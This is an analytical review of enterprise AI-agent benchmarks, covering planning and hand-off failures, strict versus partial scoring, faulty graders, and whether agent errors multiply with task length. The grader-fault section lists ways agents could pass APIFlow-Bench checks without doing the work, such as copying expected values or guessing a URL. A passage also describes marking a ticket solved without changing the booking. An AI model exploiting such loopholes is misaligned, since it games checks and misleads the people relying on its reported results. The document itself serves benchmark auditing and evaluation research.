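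More reasoning mainly helped agents do work they had previously left undone. Barres and colleagues ran nine models at a lower and a higher reasoning setting. The pass rate rose from 82.1% to 87.5% on checks that require an action, cutting failures by 30%, and from 72.1% to 74.9% on checks that forbid one, cutting failures by 10%. The difference between the two gains is likely real but not certain, because it was only 2.6 points and narrowly missed statistical significance when the researchers calculated it task by task.

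A further experiment suggests why extra reasoning might not help. Barres and colleagues showed five models the records of completed workdays, without the checks, and asked whether the agent had handled the day well. Four of the five objected to only 22% to 38% of the failed runs. In the television task, OpenAI's Astra 6.2 had offered the advertiser a slot too early on two workdays. All 30 assessments of those days approved of its work, and 19 defended the offer. Claude Fable 5.2 wrote that "the slot is hers to schedule", although the agent could have learned otherwise from the advertiser's contract in its files.

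An agent working from that judgement would make the offer on purpose, so handling email better would not prevent the failure. However, Astra 6.2 was able to follow the rule. On a third workday, it waited for the manager's approval and passed every check.

### Handing work to another department

A company also divides its work, so a plan has to include who does what. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces EntCollabBench, a simulated company of 11 agents in six departments. Each agent can use only its own department's business systems and shared ones such as email. The agents have separate memories, so they have to pass on whatever their colleagues need to know. Each request describes a goal and goes to one agent, which has to work out which others to involve. Of the 300 tasks, 200 involve changing business records and 100 involve making an approval decision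 under company policy.

Forty of the tasks that change records consist of several subtasks in sequence. An agent passes its part of a subtask if at least two of three judging models classify its required actions as completed. The subtask passes only if every agent involved passes. If one subtask fails, all later ones count as failed.

| Model | Subtasks passed | Whole workflows passed |
|---|---|---|
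| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.3% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.7% | 5.0% |

The figures imply that most of DeepSeek V4 Pro's failures came at the end of the workflow. The percentages match a total of 120 subtasks, or three per workflow. DeepSeek passed 94 subtasks, including 60 in the 20 workflows it completed. The other 34 were in the 20 workflows it failed, where it could have passed at most two subtasks each. At least 14 of those workflows must have failed only at the last subtask, which typically involves coordinating with colleagues and closing the case.

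Yu and colleagues found that agents often left out a necessary hand-off, made it too early, or omitted information that the next agent needed. The specialist agent that maintains the company's help articles did much better when it started a job than when it came late in the chain. An agent cannot publish an article, however capable it is, if the request doesn't include the text. *OrchBench* (2026), which scores plans for teams of agents in a simulation, similarly found that omitted hand-offs were rare in plans for about six agents, but that some models left out many more in plans for about 30.

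Some of the late failures are errors in execution rather than planning. In the same closing stage, agents used the wrong sender's identity, formatted messages incorrectly or treated a pronoun as the name of a chat channel. The agents had correctly decided to take these steps, so better plans would not remove the errors.

### Whether stronger models still need a plan

Malay and colleagues ran the human-plan experiment on models that are now at least a generation old, and newer ones may work out more of the steps themselves. When Artificial Analysis ran the benchmark in July 2026, again without human plans, the best score was nearly 14 points higher than in the original evaluation. More reasoning had already helped older models in the departments with long policies. When Malay and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning setting from low to high, its score rose from 1.1% to 16.3% in customer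 service and from zero to 16.3% in human resources. In IT service management, it reached 6.1% at the medium setting and did no better at the high one.

The pattern across departments has changed less than the top score. In the July results, human resources and IT service management were still the hardest, with success rates of 26% and 28%, compared with 58% in email. This could be because agents still miss steps that the policy implies, but ambiguous rules in those departments would produce the same pattern.

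In more recent results from CoworkerBench, from November 2026, the three strongest configurations passed 96.1% of the technical checks, 89.2% of the organisational checks that did not concern discretion or fairness, and 74.1% of those that did. Stronger models have therefore reduced this weakness without removing it. Confidentiality may improve least reliably as models become more capable. Across 15 models, a broad index of capability correlated at only 0.30 with success on the 36 confidentiality checks, compared with 0.87 on all the others. However, this difference was no longer statistically significant when Barres and colleagues excluded the models they had used to select the tasks and the newer versions of those models.

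Nobody appears to have repeated the human-plan experiment on the leading models of late 2026. The closest work tests other kinds of plan. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) grades plans separately from their execution in 4,209 cases, and reports that improved plans led to better execution on two existing tests of tool use. A direct repeat would give a current model the same request with no plan, with only the human planner's reading of the rules, and with the full human plan. If the reading alone produced most of the gain, the main problem would be interpreting policy. If only the full plan helped, agents would still be failing to work out the steps. If neither helped, the remaining failures would have to come from execution or the tasks themselves.

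## The view that strict scoring and faulty tasks exaggerate the failure

Benchmark scores may also make agents look worse than they are. An agent fails a task with many checks if it misses one, so its success rate can be low even when it nearly completes many tasks. Some misses may be the benchmark's fault, because a check rejects correct work or a task has no fair solution. If both problems are common, agents' errors and missing plans account for less of the low scores.

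### One file too many

In the audit-folder task from EnterpriseOps-Gym, the agent prepares four documents for outside auditors and marks two incidents as resolved. Artificial Analysis describes five checks, which test that both incidents are resolved, that the folder exists, that it contains exactly four files, and that the auditors have permission to view it. An agent that did everything else correctly but put a fifth file in the folder, or closed the incidents instead of resolving them, would score zero, the same as an agent that did nothing.

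Whether this is too harsh depends on the file. A spare copy of the audit checklist would be harmless, but a confidential document in a folder shared with outsiders could do a great deal of harm. The check only counts files, so it treats the two alike. The grading is also lenient in places. The agent is supposed to star the folder and delete an obsolete budget report, but none of the five checks, as Artificial Analysis describes them, covers either instruction.

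Claude Fable 5 passed 79% of checks in the same benchmark but only 51% of tasks, which gives a rough idea of how close its failures came to passing. Tasks in the original benchmark have 5.3 checks on average. If the same is true of Artificial Analysis' version, the model missed about 1.1 checks per task. All of those misses were in the 49% of tasks it failed, so it missed about 2.3 checks per failed task. Single misses may still be common, since a few complete failures could raise the average. One mistake can also fail several checks, as when an agent never creates the audit folder. But the typical failure is probably further from complete than the fifth-file example suggests.

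APIFlow-Bench provides clearer cases of nearly complete work. Wan counted 409 failed runs on its longest chains, which have 20 subtasks each. In 169 of those runs, the agent left the simulated applications in the right state but reported the wrong final answer. Wan scores these as failures because the user had asked for the answer. A user who needs one figure for a report gains little from correct records if the figure is wrong.

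### The case against partial credit

Zapier and ServiceNow both chose strict scoring for their headline results. Clifton (2026) writes in *Introducing AutomationBench* that what matters to a business is whether the agent got the work done correctly. Shepard and Salimans write that "businesses do not want partially completed workflows." Malay and colleagues record the share of checks that agents pass, but they warn that it can mislead, because an agent may pass the checks on trivial parts of a job, such as the initial setup, and fail those on the job's main purpose, company rules, or side effects.

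Checks for forbidden actions add to the problem. In Zapier's example of the Meridian deal, three of the six checks test whether the agent avoided notifying the wrong teams. An agent that does nothing passes all three, so it would earn half the marks if every check counted equally. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), which describes an open model for office work, reports partial scores on AutomationBench only after removing the credit a model could earn by doing nothing.

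A partly completed task can also be worse than one never started. Malay and colleagues describe an agent that had to create a topic under a particular category in the human resources system. It did not look up the available categories and created a topic that belonged to none of them, so someone would have to find and repair the record. Similarly, if an agent handling the quiet-room request at the travel company marked the ticket as solved without changing the booking, it would meet one requirement but leave the guest worse off, because staff would have no reason to look at the ticket again.

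Partial credit is more useful to people who build models. When most scores are close to zero, as on AutomationBench in April 2026, a model can improve a good deal before it completes many more tasks. *Occamy-1.0* gives both scores because the strict rate alone hides most of the change between successive versions of a model. Partial credit can also matter to an employer whose staff review the agent's work, provided they can tell which part is missing, but the agent's own report is a poor guide to that. Strict scoring is the better measure for an agent that works unsupervised, which is the situation these benchmarks mostly simulate.

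### Faults in the graders

Even a sensible rule gives the wrong result if the checks are faulty. Wan had an independent reviewer try to break APIFlow-Bench's finished grader, and confirmed six faults by running each one against the simulated server:

| Fault | Effect | Wan's correction |
|---|---|---|
| The grader expected the status code 200, but the server correctly returns 201 for a new record | Rejects correct work | Accept either code |
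| The grader required "USD" with an amount, although the agent had no source for the currency | Rejects correct work | Compare only the number |
| The agent could copy the expected value from text it already had | Accepts wrong work | Use a value that only the right request returns |
| A summary page gave the total that the agent was supposed to collect from many pages | Accepts wrong work | Remove the total and put a marker on the last page |
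| The agent could reach the final value by guessing one web address | Accepts wrong work | Require the earlier steps and an identifier that is hard to guess |
| The agent could read a value before the publishing step that should produce it | Accepts wrong work | Release the value only after publishing |

Four of the six faults made agents look better than they were. Wan found all of them after the grader had passed the automatic tests, so similar faults probably remain in benchmarks that have had no hostile review.

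However, another check on APIFlow-Bench suggests that its grader may be too strict. Wan asked a language model to judge 935 runs on the longest chains, and it agreed with the grader on 733. In 198 of the 202 disagreements, the model found a run defensible that the grader had failed. But language models can be lenient judges. In CoworkerBench, most of the models that judged completed workdays without seeing the checks approved more than half of the failed ones.

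Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) give a firmer estimate, using human reviewers, in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*. They re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models labelled every run, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including every run the models disagreed on. The agent had completed the task in 10.7% of the 150 runs, and the task was broken in another 4.7%, so about 15% of the failure verdicts were wrong.

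These errors were concentrated in certain benchmarks. On WebArena, which uses simulated websites, 5 of the 23 runs graded as failures were successes. WorkArena, which tests agents in ServiceNow's business software, had no confirmed errors in 24 runs. Its grader inspects records and fields, much as EnterpriseOps-Gym's does, so the result is encouraging for benchmarks of this kind, but the sample is small. If 10% of WorkArena's failures were graded wrongly, a sample of 24 would still contain no errors about 8% of the time.

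Even correcting for the overall error rate would close only part of the gap. If 15.3% of Claude Fable 5's recorded failures in EnterpriseOps-Gym were wrong and all became passes, its success rate would rise from 51% to about 59%. The audit also covered only failures, so it could not find runs that were wrongly passed.

Incorrect passes were a serious problem in τ-bench, the 2024 customer service benchmark. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an agent that stopped immediately would pass 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. Some of these tasks require the agent to refuse a request, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The database should then stay unchanged, as it also does when the agent does nothing.

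Researchers have since corrected many of τ-bench's tasks. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version, repairs 6 of the 50 airline tasks and 12 of the 114 retail tasks because they were invalid in the original. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) finds that Sierra, the company that develops τ-bench, made substantive changes to 29 of the 50 airline tasks between the versions of June 2025 and March 2026. Sierra edited the customers' instructions, the reference actions and the checks, but left the text of the airline's policy unchanged. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 19 points higher on a cleaned version of the airline tasks than on the originals, which is among the best evidence that faulty tasks can exaggerate failure.

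Newer versions have faults too. *SENTINEL* (2026) replayed 2,572 failed runs on the banking tasks that Sierra later added, and found tasks that no correct agent could pass because their reference solutions contradicted the policy or the customer's instructions, or depended on something neither specified. Other benchmarks have similar problems. *Veritas* (2026) audited the graders of 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a test of computer-use agents, and confirmed that 27 graders accepted wrong work or rejected correct work. In MCP-Atlas, which uses a language model as the grader, the verdict on 72 of 500 tasks changed when the model graded the same input again.

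The program that runs the agent can also be at fault. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, discarded their results for one τ-bench agent because its program had leaked data. They found the leak after paying for the runs, by having a language model search the logs.

### Hard tasks and broken tasks

A low pass rate alone doesn't show whether tasks are hard or broken, because agents fail both. Wan ran into this problem when trying to make APIFlow-Bench harder with extra login steps, tighter limits and more decoys. Claude Opus 4.8 kept solving tasks when it could discover the way past an obstacle, but when it could not, it correctly reported that it was blocked and the pass rate fell to zero. A task with a hidden requirement also favours a reckless agent, which may guess correctly, over a careful one that stops.

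To tell agent errors from faulty tasks, a reviewer has to ask what the agent could have known. Under the rubric in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), the agent is at fault if the prompt states a requirement clearly and the agent misreads, ignores or forgets it. The task is at fault if something needed to pass is not in the prompt, the supplied files or standard knowledge of the field, even if the agent made other mistakes.

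By this standard, the missing email in the support case was the agent's mistake, because the address was in the company's records. The disputed label on the article is harder to judge.

Low pass rates are still useful for deciding which tasks to review. *τ-bench* (2024) describes running GPT-4 Turbo at least 40 times on each retail task, then re-examining the annotations of tasks with no successes. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a similar review of 138 problems from a coding benchmark. In 59.4% of them, flaws in the tests or the description made the problem extremely difficult or impossible. The most common flaw was a test that required a particular implementation and so rejected other correct solutions. The percentage applies only to the audited problems and is little guide to business tasks, but it shows that faulty tests can cause many of the failures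 on a benchmark.

If a later model solves a task properly, the task was not broken. AutomationBench's strict scores rose steeply between April and December 2026, which suggests that many of its tasks were hard rather than broken, although corrections to the tasks may explain some of the increase.

### Five months at 51.1%

EnterpriseOps-Gym has had no such improvement. In early December, the best score in Artificial Analysis' version was still 51.1%, the same as in July, even though the company had tested newer models.

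Some of the tasks have faults. Malay and colleagues published 649 tasks with their checks, so outsiders can inspect both. In *Learning by Doing*, Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) excluded 24 of these tasks as defective and used the other 625 in an experiment. They found a policy that demands a field the simulated server lacks, and checks that an agent cannot pass if it obeys the policy. They also report that the public version of Stirrup, Artificial Analysis' harness, could not convert the descriptions of 27 tools, which affected 105 tasks.

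These faults are too few to explain a ceiling near 50%. Even if agents failed all 24 defective tasks and another 105 because of the tools, about 80% of the public tasks would remain. Artificial Analysis' setup may not have the conversion problem. But removing only the clearly defective tasks leaves those with ambiguous rules, and there could be many more of these. The experiment with human plans is consistent with this possibility, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 still failed two-thirds of the IT tasks when it had a correct plan.

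The July results by department are evidence that broken tasks don't account for all of the leading model's failures. GPT-5.5 ranked only 20th of 28 models in workplace chat, but it came first in customer service, ahead of the overall leader, Claude Fable 5. It must therefore have passed some customer service tasks that Claude Fable 5 failed.

Artificial Analysis has said it will adopt any updates ServiceNow makes to the benchmark. It already offers a version of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, with the same tasks and updated graders. But its EnterpriseOps-Gym leaderboard had no correction notice in early December, and the cause of the plateau is still unresolved. To find it, someone would have to read each task that all the leading models fail and decide whether a careful person could have passed it.

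### Professionals in the agent's seat

Few benchmarks report how people do on the same tasks. EnterpriseOps-Gym's reference solutions come from the people who wrote the tasks, so they show that a task is possible but not how often a newcomer would complete it. Barres and colleagues tested newcomers directly by having 54 professionals take the agent's place in CoworkerBench, some with an AI assistant and some without. They found no human scores reported for the nine similar benchmarks they reviewed.

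Professionals working alone met 39.6% of the checks and passed only 6.2% of their workdays in full. Having an AI assistant raised the share of checks they met by about 20 percentage points. The best agent, OpenAI's Astra 6.2, passed 68.2% of tasks on a single run.

Barres and colleagues treat the human scores as a minimum, so these numbers do not mean that agents are better at office work than people. Each participant had just arrived at an unfamiliar company, and the simulated clock ran eight times faster than real time. The agents were under much less time pressure, because an agent's turn takes 30 simulated seconds however much it reads. Participants explained 286 of the checks they had missed, and said they would have met, or probably would have met, 204 of them in their own jobs.

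The comparison still partly supports the complaint about strict scoring. People who are presumably competent at their jobs failed almost every workday under the rule that benchmarks apply to agents, so a low strict score alone is weak evidence that a worker is incompetent. But they also missed most of the individual checks, so strict scoring was not the main reason they failed.

On 27 tasks, the average agent led the professionals by 26 points on technical checks and 21 points on most organisational ones, but by only 1 point on checks of discretion and fairness, with a margin of error of more than ten points either way. The fast clock probably hurt people's scores less on those checks, because keeping a colleague's secret takes little reading or typing. The agents' low scores there could therefore reflect a real weakness, or checks that are hard for anyone to satisfy.

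Barres and colleagues also looked for unfair checks. Quality reviewers rated individual checks 562 times and called them fair in 501 cases, and the researchers then fixed the problems that the reviewers had upheld. The model that grades the runs disagreed with human reviewers on 8 of 150 runs. In all eight it passed a run that they failed, so its errors would make the published scores too high.

### Working with a whole company's files

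A benchmark can also overstate how well agents would do in a real job by doing part of the job for them. Task writers usually select the files that go with a task, so the agent never has to find them among everything else a company stores. Hua and Lian (2026) measured how much this helps in *WorkWorlds*.

Hua and Lian reconstructed a pharmaceutical business from records donated by a real company, and had two experts with over ten years' experience write eight tasks based on events that had happened there. Each expert also picked the files an agent would need for every task, typically about nine, whereas an employee in some positions could see 775. The researchers then ran Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks with either the experts' selection or all the files the employee could see, 192 runs in total. They scored the runs on 72 criteria.

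| | Experts' selection | All the employee's materials |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria passed | 76.7% | 68.0% |
| Criteria for which the agent read sufficient evidence | 90.4% | 72.8% |
| Criteria passed when it had read that evidence | 82.7% | 84.2% |
| Files and records read per run | 15.2 | 28.6 |

When given all the materials, agents read nearly twice as much but found the necessary evidence less often. Once they had found it, they did about as well as they did with fewer materials. Hua and Lian calculate that the difference in finding evidence is large enough to account for the whole 8.7-point drop in the pass rate. The size of that drop is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 15.6 points, because the study used only eight tasks from one company.

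Giving the agents the experts' selection of files also narrowed Claude Opus 5's lead over Grok 4.6, from 14.2 points when both had to search all the materials to 7.7 points. A benchmark that supplies the right files can therefore understate the advantage of a model that is good at finding them.

In one task, about defending a validation, agents scored 13 points lower with the experts' files, although they found the required evidence equally often either way. Hua and Lian suggest that the experts had left out related records that agents needed to understand the evidence. Switching from one expert's selection to the other's for the same task changed the pass rate by 6.6 points on average. A task author's choices can therefore lower a score as well as raise it, but the experts' smaller set of files helped in seven of the eight tasks.

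Several of the benchmarks with low scores give agents similar help. EnterpriseOps-Gym supplies the relevant policy and, in its standard setting, only the tools a task needs. If the results from *WorkWorlds* carry over, agents that had to find the policy themselves would score lower on those tasks than the published results.

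## Does success fall with length as multiplied errors predict?

If small errors multiply along a workflow, an agent that gets each step right with probability p should complete a job of n steps with probability pⁿ, so its results on short jobs should predict its results on long ones. In rough tests using published scores from enterprise benchmarks, agents usually complete more of the long jobs than this formula predicts, sometimes many times more, although each comparison has flaws. Unless a source is named, the predictions below are simple calculations from published scores, not results that the benchmarks' builders reported.

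### Single subtasks and chains of 20

APIFlow-Bench is the most direct test because it uses the same subtasks alone and in chains. Wan starts with a simulated set of web services and has a model write a subtask for it. In the measuring-station task, for example, the agent must renew an expired access token before it can fetch the reading. The next subtask starts from the records left by a successful run, and some subtasks need an identifier that an earlier one created. The benchmark has 241 single subtasks and 226 chains of different lengths, including eleven with the full 20 subtasks.

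Eighteen of the 19 models passed between 88% and 97% of the single subtasks. If failures were independent, such models would pass between 0.88²⁰, or about 8%, and 0.97²⁰, or about 54%, of the longest chains. The 19 models actually passed between 44% and 73%, and every one of them did better than its own prediction:

| Model | Single subtasks passed | Predicted for 20 subtasks | 20-subtask chains passed |
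|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.9% | 35% | 72.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.0% | 44% | 69.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.9% | 23% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.5% | 49% | 60.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 88.2% | 8% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 76.7% | 0.5% | 43.6% |

The observed rates are imprecise because there are only eleven chains. The 90% interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 45.5% to 90.9%. For 14 of the 19 models, the lower end of the interval is still above the prediction, but all the models faced the same eleven chains, so these results are not independent.

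An average over all subtasks also hides differences between the simulated worlds. Wan therefore predicted the success rate for each chain by multiplying each model's success rates on the particular subtasks in it, leaving out two worlds with problems described below. For chains of two subtasks, the predicted and observed rates were both about 84%. For chains of 20, the predicted rate was 41.4% and the observed rate was 74.4%. The observed drop of about ten points over 18 additional subtasks is equivalent to a loss of about 0.7% per subtask, compared with about 8% per subtask over the first two.

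The largest flaw in this comparison is that a chain of 20 subtasks doesn't require the agent to complete all 20. The agent receives one condensed goal, centred on the last subtask. The grader checks only the final answer, the final state and any earlier results that something later depends on, and such dependencies are rare by design. Successful runs on the longest chains made a median of 14 tool calls, fewer than one per subtask. If these chains contain much less work than their length suggests, the formula could still be right. The formula would predict GPT-5.5's 72.7% for a chain of about six subtasks. But no single shorter length fits every model, since the same calculation gives about three subtasks for GPT-5.4 mini and 14 for Claude Sonnet 5.

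Models did much worse where the grader enforced intermediate steps. No model passed any of 18 chains in 95 attempts at each, and 17 of these chains come from the two worlds where the grader most often checks such steps. A reference solution passes all 18, so they are solvable, but the condensed instruction omits some steps the grader requires. Wan leaves open whether the models failed because of the instruction or because of their abilities. The 74.4% rate therefore comes mainly from chains whose intermediate steps the grader doesn't check. With such failed chains included, the rate for 20 subtasks is 60.9%.

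These chains also largely explain why the pass rate was only 6% on the longest chains about authentication (proving a user's identity to a service), a figure Wan reported at the benchmark's launch. Of the three such chains, two are among those that no model passed, and the third has a pass rate of 17.9%.

Screening also affects the prediction because Wan kept only subtasks that Claude Opus 4.8 could solve. Most models therefore score close to 100% on single subtasks, where a small error in p changes the prediction a great deal. Wan did not require any model to solve an assembled chain before adding it to the benchmark.

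Wan suggests another explanation besides selective grading, which is that a model that copes with the early part of a world tends to cope with the rest, so failures concentrate in particular places instead of multiplying. The scores on the twelve chains of ten subtasks support this. No model passed more than 75.0% of its runs, and nine models passed exactly 75.0%. One would expect this if almost every attempt failed on three of the chains and almost none failed on the other nine. In that case, success depends more on which chain an agent receives than on how many subtasks the chain contains.

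### Short and long tasks in EnterpriseOps-Gym

Malay and colleagues sorted EnterpriseOps-Gym's tasks by the number of steps in the human reference solution, though the benchmark has no matched short and long versions of the same work. Commercial models completed on average about 35% of 4-step tasks and just under 20% of 16-step tasks. Success rates fell more for open-weight models, by about 19 percentage points compared with about 16 for commercial models, and some open-weight models fell close to 10% on the longest tasks.

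If the formula held, a 35% success rate over 4 steps would imply a step accuracy of 77%, since 0.77⁴ is about 0.35. Success over 16 steps would then be 0.35⁴, or 1.5%, but the observed rate is 19%, more than ten times higher. Starting instead from the 16-step rate gives a step accuracy of 90%, which would mean 66% success over 4 steps, nearly double the observed 35%.

Malay and colleagues attribute the decline to a rapid accumulation of errors, but the curve shows that agents already fail about 65% of the shortest tasks. Both averages would fit a model in which agents fail 57% of tasks whatever their length and have a 5% chance of a fatal error at each step of the others:

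0.43 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 35%

0.43 × 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 19%

Two adjustable numbers can fit any two points, so this is an illustration, not evidence for those particular values. It shows how errors could multiply at a believable rate and still explain only part of the failure. The rest would come from something that affects short and long tasks alike, such as a missed rule or a faulty check.

Long tasks also differ from short ones in content. Customer service and human resources have the longest reference solutions, and they also have long policies. The results by department suggest that content can matter more than length:

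| Department | Average steps in the reference solution | Tasks completed by Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 6.2 | 51.9% |
| Calendar | 7.0 | 43.2% |
| Hybrid | 7.8 | 30.7% |
| File storage | 8.7 | 49.5% |
| IT service management | 9.0 | 23.8% |
| Workplace chat | 9.4 | 50.0% |
| Human resources | 10.5 | 32.1% |
| Customer service | 12.1 | 34.2% |

Tasks in workplace chat are slightly longer than those in IT service management, yet Claude Opus 4.5 completed more than twice as many of them. Hybrid tasks are shorter than average and among the hardest, probably because they combine departments. If the harder departments have more of the long tasks, some of the decline in success with length is due to differences between departments.

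The true decline could also be steeper than the curve shows, because task writers discarded easy drafts, many of them perhaps short, and because mixing easy and hard tasks flattens the curve. The averages therefore rule out the same per-step accuracy for all tasks, but not a constant error rate within each task.

### Checks that fail together

The same kind of calculation applies to the checks within a task. In the run by Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5 passed 79% of checks, and tasks in the original benchmark have 5.3 checks on average. If checks failed independently, the model would complete about 29% of tasks (0.79⁵·³), but it completed 51%.

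Other models exceed the prediction by more. In the original evaluation by Malay and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 67.7% of checks, which would imply a success rate of 13%, but it completed 37.0% of the tasks. Qwen3-4B passed 46.8% of checks, which would imply a success rate of 2%, but it completed 15.3%.

Part of the difference arises because tasks have different numbers of checks. Suppose every task had five checks and the model passed each with 79% probability. It would complete 31% of the tasks. If half the tasks had two checks and half had eight, the average would still be five, but the model would complete 62% of the two-check tasks and 15% of the eight-check tasks, or 39% overall. Some EnterpriseOps-Gym tasks have as many as 44 checks, so this effect could be large.

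Failures also cluster, because one mistake, such as never creating the audit folder, can cause several checks to fail. More tasks pass in full when the same number of failed checks is concentrated in fewer tasks.

This calculation is limited evidence about steps, however, because it is based on checks. Agents whose errors were independent from step to step could still fail checks in clusters. The result is evidence against a simpler claim, that strict scores are low because an agent has many separate chances to miss a check. A model that passed 79% of independent checks would have a much lower strict score than Claude Fable 5 does.

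### Chains in which every task counts

*ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a screen, avoids the selective grading in APIFlow-Bench. It joins tasks from OSWorld, an existing test of desktop work, into 347 chains of two to four tasks. Every task keeps its original check, and a chain passes only if all its tasks pass. A program selected tasks that could follow one another, for example by excluding a task that would delete a file needed later.

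The agents received each chain in two forms, with all the tasks in one request or with one task at a time. The total limit was the same, 75 steps per task. The chains divide fairly evenly among the three lengths, so an approximate prediction is the average of p², p³ and p⁴, where p is the share of individual tasks that the agent completed within the chains:

| Model | Presentation | Tasks completed | Predicted chains | Completed chains |
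|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | All at once | 49% | 14% | 15% |
| GPT-5.5 | One at a time | 63% | 27% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | All at once | 32% | 5% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One at a time | 50% | 15% | 17% |
| Kimi 2.5 | All at once | 23% | 2% | 5% |
| Kimi 2.5 | One at a time | 41% | 9% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | All at once | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One at a time | 23% | 2% | 2% |

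Multiplication predicts completion rates much better here than in the enterprise data. Most completion rates are slightly above the predictions, and only Claude Opus 4.7 with all tasks at once exceeds its prediction by several points. This suggests that selective grading explains much of the gap in APIFlow-Bench. But these chains have only two to four tasks, so failures have less opportunity to cluster than in a chain of 20.

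Completion also depended on how the models received the tasks. GPT-5.5 completed twice as many chains when it received the same tasks one at a time rather than all at once, and Siu and colleagues found significant gains for three of the four models. They do not treat length on its own as a measure of difficulty, partly because GPT-5.5's completion rate did not fall steadily with length when it received all the tasks at once. The rate was 24% for two tasks, 4% for three and 13% for four.

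Because p comes from runs of whole chains, the calculation tests only whether failures in different tasks are independent. If being part of a chain made every task harder, p would already reflect the added difficulty. Measuring that effect would require running the same tasks alone, but the published OSWorld score that Siu and colleagues show for comparison covers different tasks.

### Cases where success falls faster

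Some studies outside enterprise software report steeper declines than the formula predicts. Wang and colleagues' HORIZON study lengthened tasks in four areas: websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. The researchers either inserted necessary steps, such as an extra permission check, or combined several tasks into one. For websites and operating systems, they started with tasks that GPT-5 mini had solved every time in a baseline run. Success eventually dropped sharply in all four areas, after few extensions for websites and after more for operating systems and databases.

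Wang and colleagues say that success generally stays fairly stable at first and then collapses. If errors simply multiplied, success would follow pⁿ, which loses the most percentage points at the beginning and then levels off. A late collapse suggests that something changes once a task passes a certain size, such as the agent losing track of its instructions. However, selecting tasks with perfect baseline scores may exaggerate the drop, because the agent will have passed some of them partly by luck.

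The clearest numbers come from the robot arms, where the GPT-5 model's success fell from 92.6% at the shortest level to 40.7%, 25.9% and 7.4% at the longer ones. Claude 4 Sonnet's fell from 96.3% to 25.9%, 11.1% and 3.7%. For the formula to explain the first drop, the second level would have to be about 12 times as long as the first for the GPT-5 model and about 36 times as long for Claude. These results are weak evidence about office agents, which can look at a record again, because the robot-arm agents had to write the complete plan in advance and could not react to what happened. The percentages are also consistent with only 27 runs per level.

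A job can fail completely when every stage works on its own. *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) describes a nine-stage investment process, from reading a client's mandate to rebalancing the portfolio. When GPT-4.1 received correct inputs at every stage, the final portfolio followed the mandate fully. When each stage used the model's own earlier outputs, adherence fell to zero, although multiplying the stages' separate success rates would have predicted near-certain success. The first stage had recorded the mandate in a plausible but non-standard form, and the program that set the portfolio's limits silently dropped those it couldn't find. A later monitoring stage approved the portfolio because it relied on the same incomplete record. This was a case study with one model and one mandate, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

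A stage can also become harder in a longer task even when earlier errors don't affect it. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) reports that agents did worse on several stages of a data analysis when they had to complete the whole pipeline. For three of those stages, the grading did not depend on earlier outputs, so inherited errors cannot explain their decline. Similarly, in Zhao's arithmetic experiments, models made more mistakes on the same steps when the task was longer.

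*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), which draws on 27 papers on agent failures, argues more broadly that success falls faster than a constant error rate predicts because agents rarely detect and undo an early mistake. But the formula pⁿ already assumes that agents never recover, so poor recovery cannot bring success below it. Success would fall below pⁿ only if agents made more errors as they went on, or found the same steps harder in a longer job.

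Their main numerical evidence is also compatible with a constant hazard rate. They cite METR's finding that leading models in early 2025 succeeded almost always on tasks that take people under four minutes and less than 10% of the time on tasks over four hours. For a model with a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes, like Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a constant hazard rate predicts about 95% success at four minutes and 6% at four hours.

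### A baseline, not a law

The conflicting results are easier to interpret if pⁿ is used as a baseline for measuring dependence between errors. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) notes that success can be higher than the product of the step accuracies if failures cluster in certain runs, and lower if success at one step tends to make success at another less likely.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) claims the opposite, that clustered errors push success below the product. Its derivation starts from the fact that clustering makes the number of errors per run more variable. But for two steps, the chance that both succeed is:

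P(both succeed) = p₁ × p₂ + covariance

When steps tend to succeed or fail together, their covariance is positive, which raises the chance of a perfect run. Clustered errors are therefore no reason to expect success below pⁿ.

An error can still make later ones more likely. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a coding agent that used GPT-4 eventually made a successful edit 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The failed edit may not have caused the whole drop, because difficult edits are more likely to fail on both first and later attempts. Success then lies above or below pⁿ depending on whether p comes from whole runs or only from short tasks.

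*The Horizon Gap*, the survey by Chen and colleagues, similarly describes independent compounding as "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It points to runs that either go well or derail completely. In Vending-Bench, where an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business over a very long period, capable models made a profit in most runs. But every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop and rarely recovered, and these breakdowns were not clearly related to how full the model's context window was. Chen and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot yet reliably predict what triggers such a breakdown.

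### An experiment that could decide

A decisive test would give the same agent the same subtasks alone and in a chain, and check the result of every stage. The instructions would need to name every required result so the agent couldn't skip work or fail a hidden requirement. Researchers would also need to run each chain many times, because they can't tell from a single run whether the chain is always too hard for the agent or the agent was unlucky.

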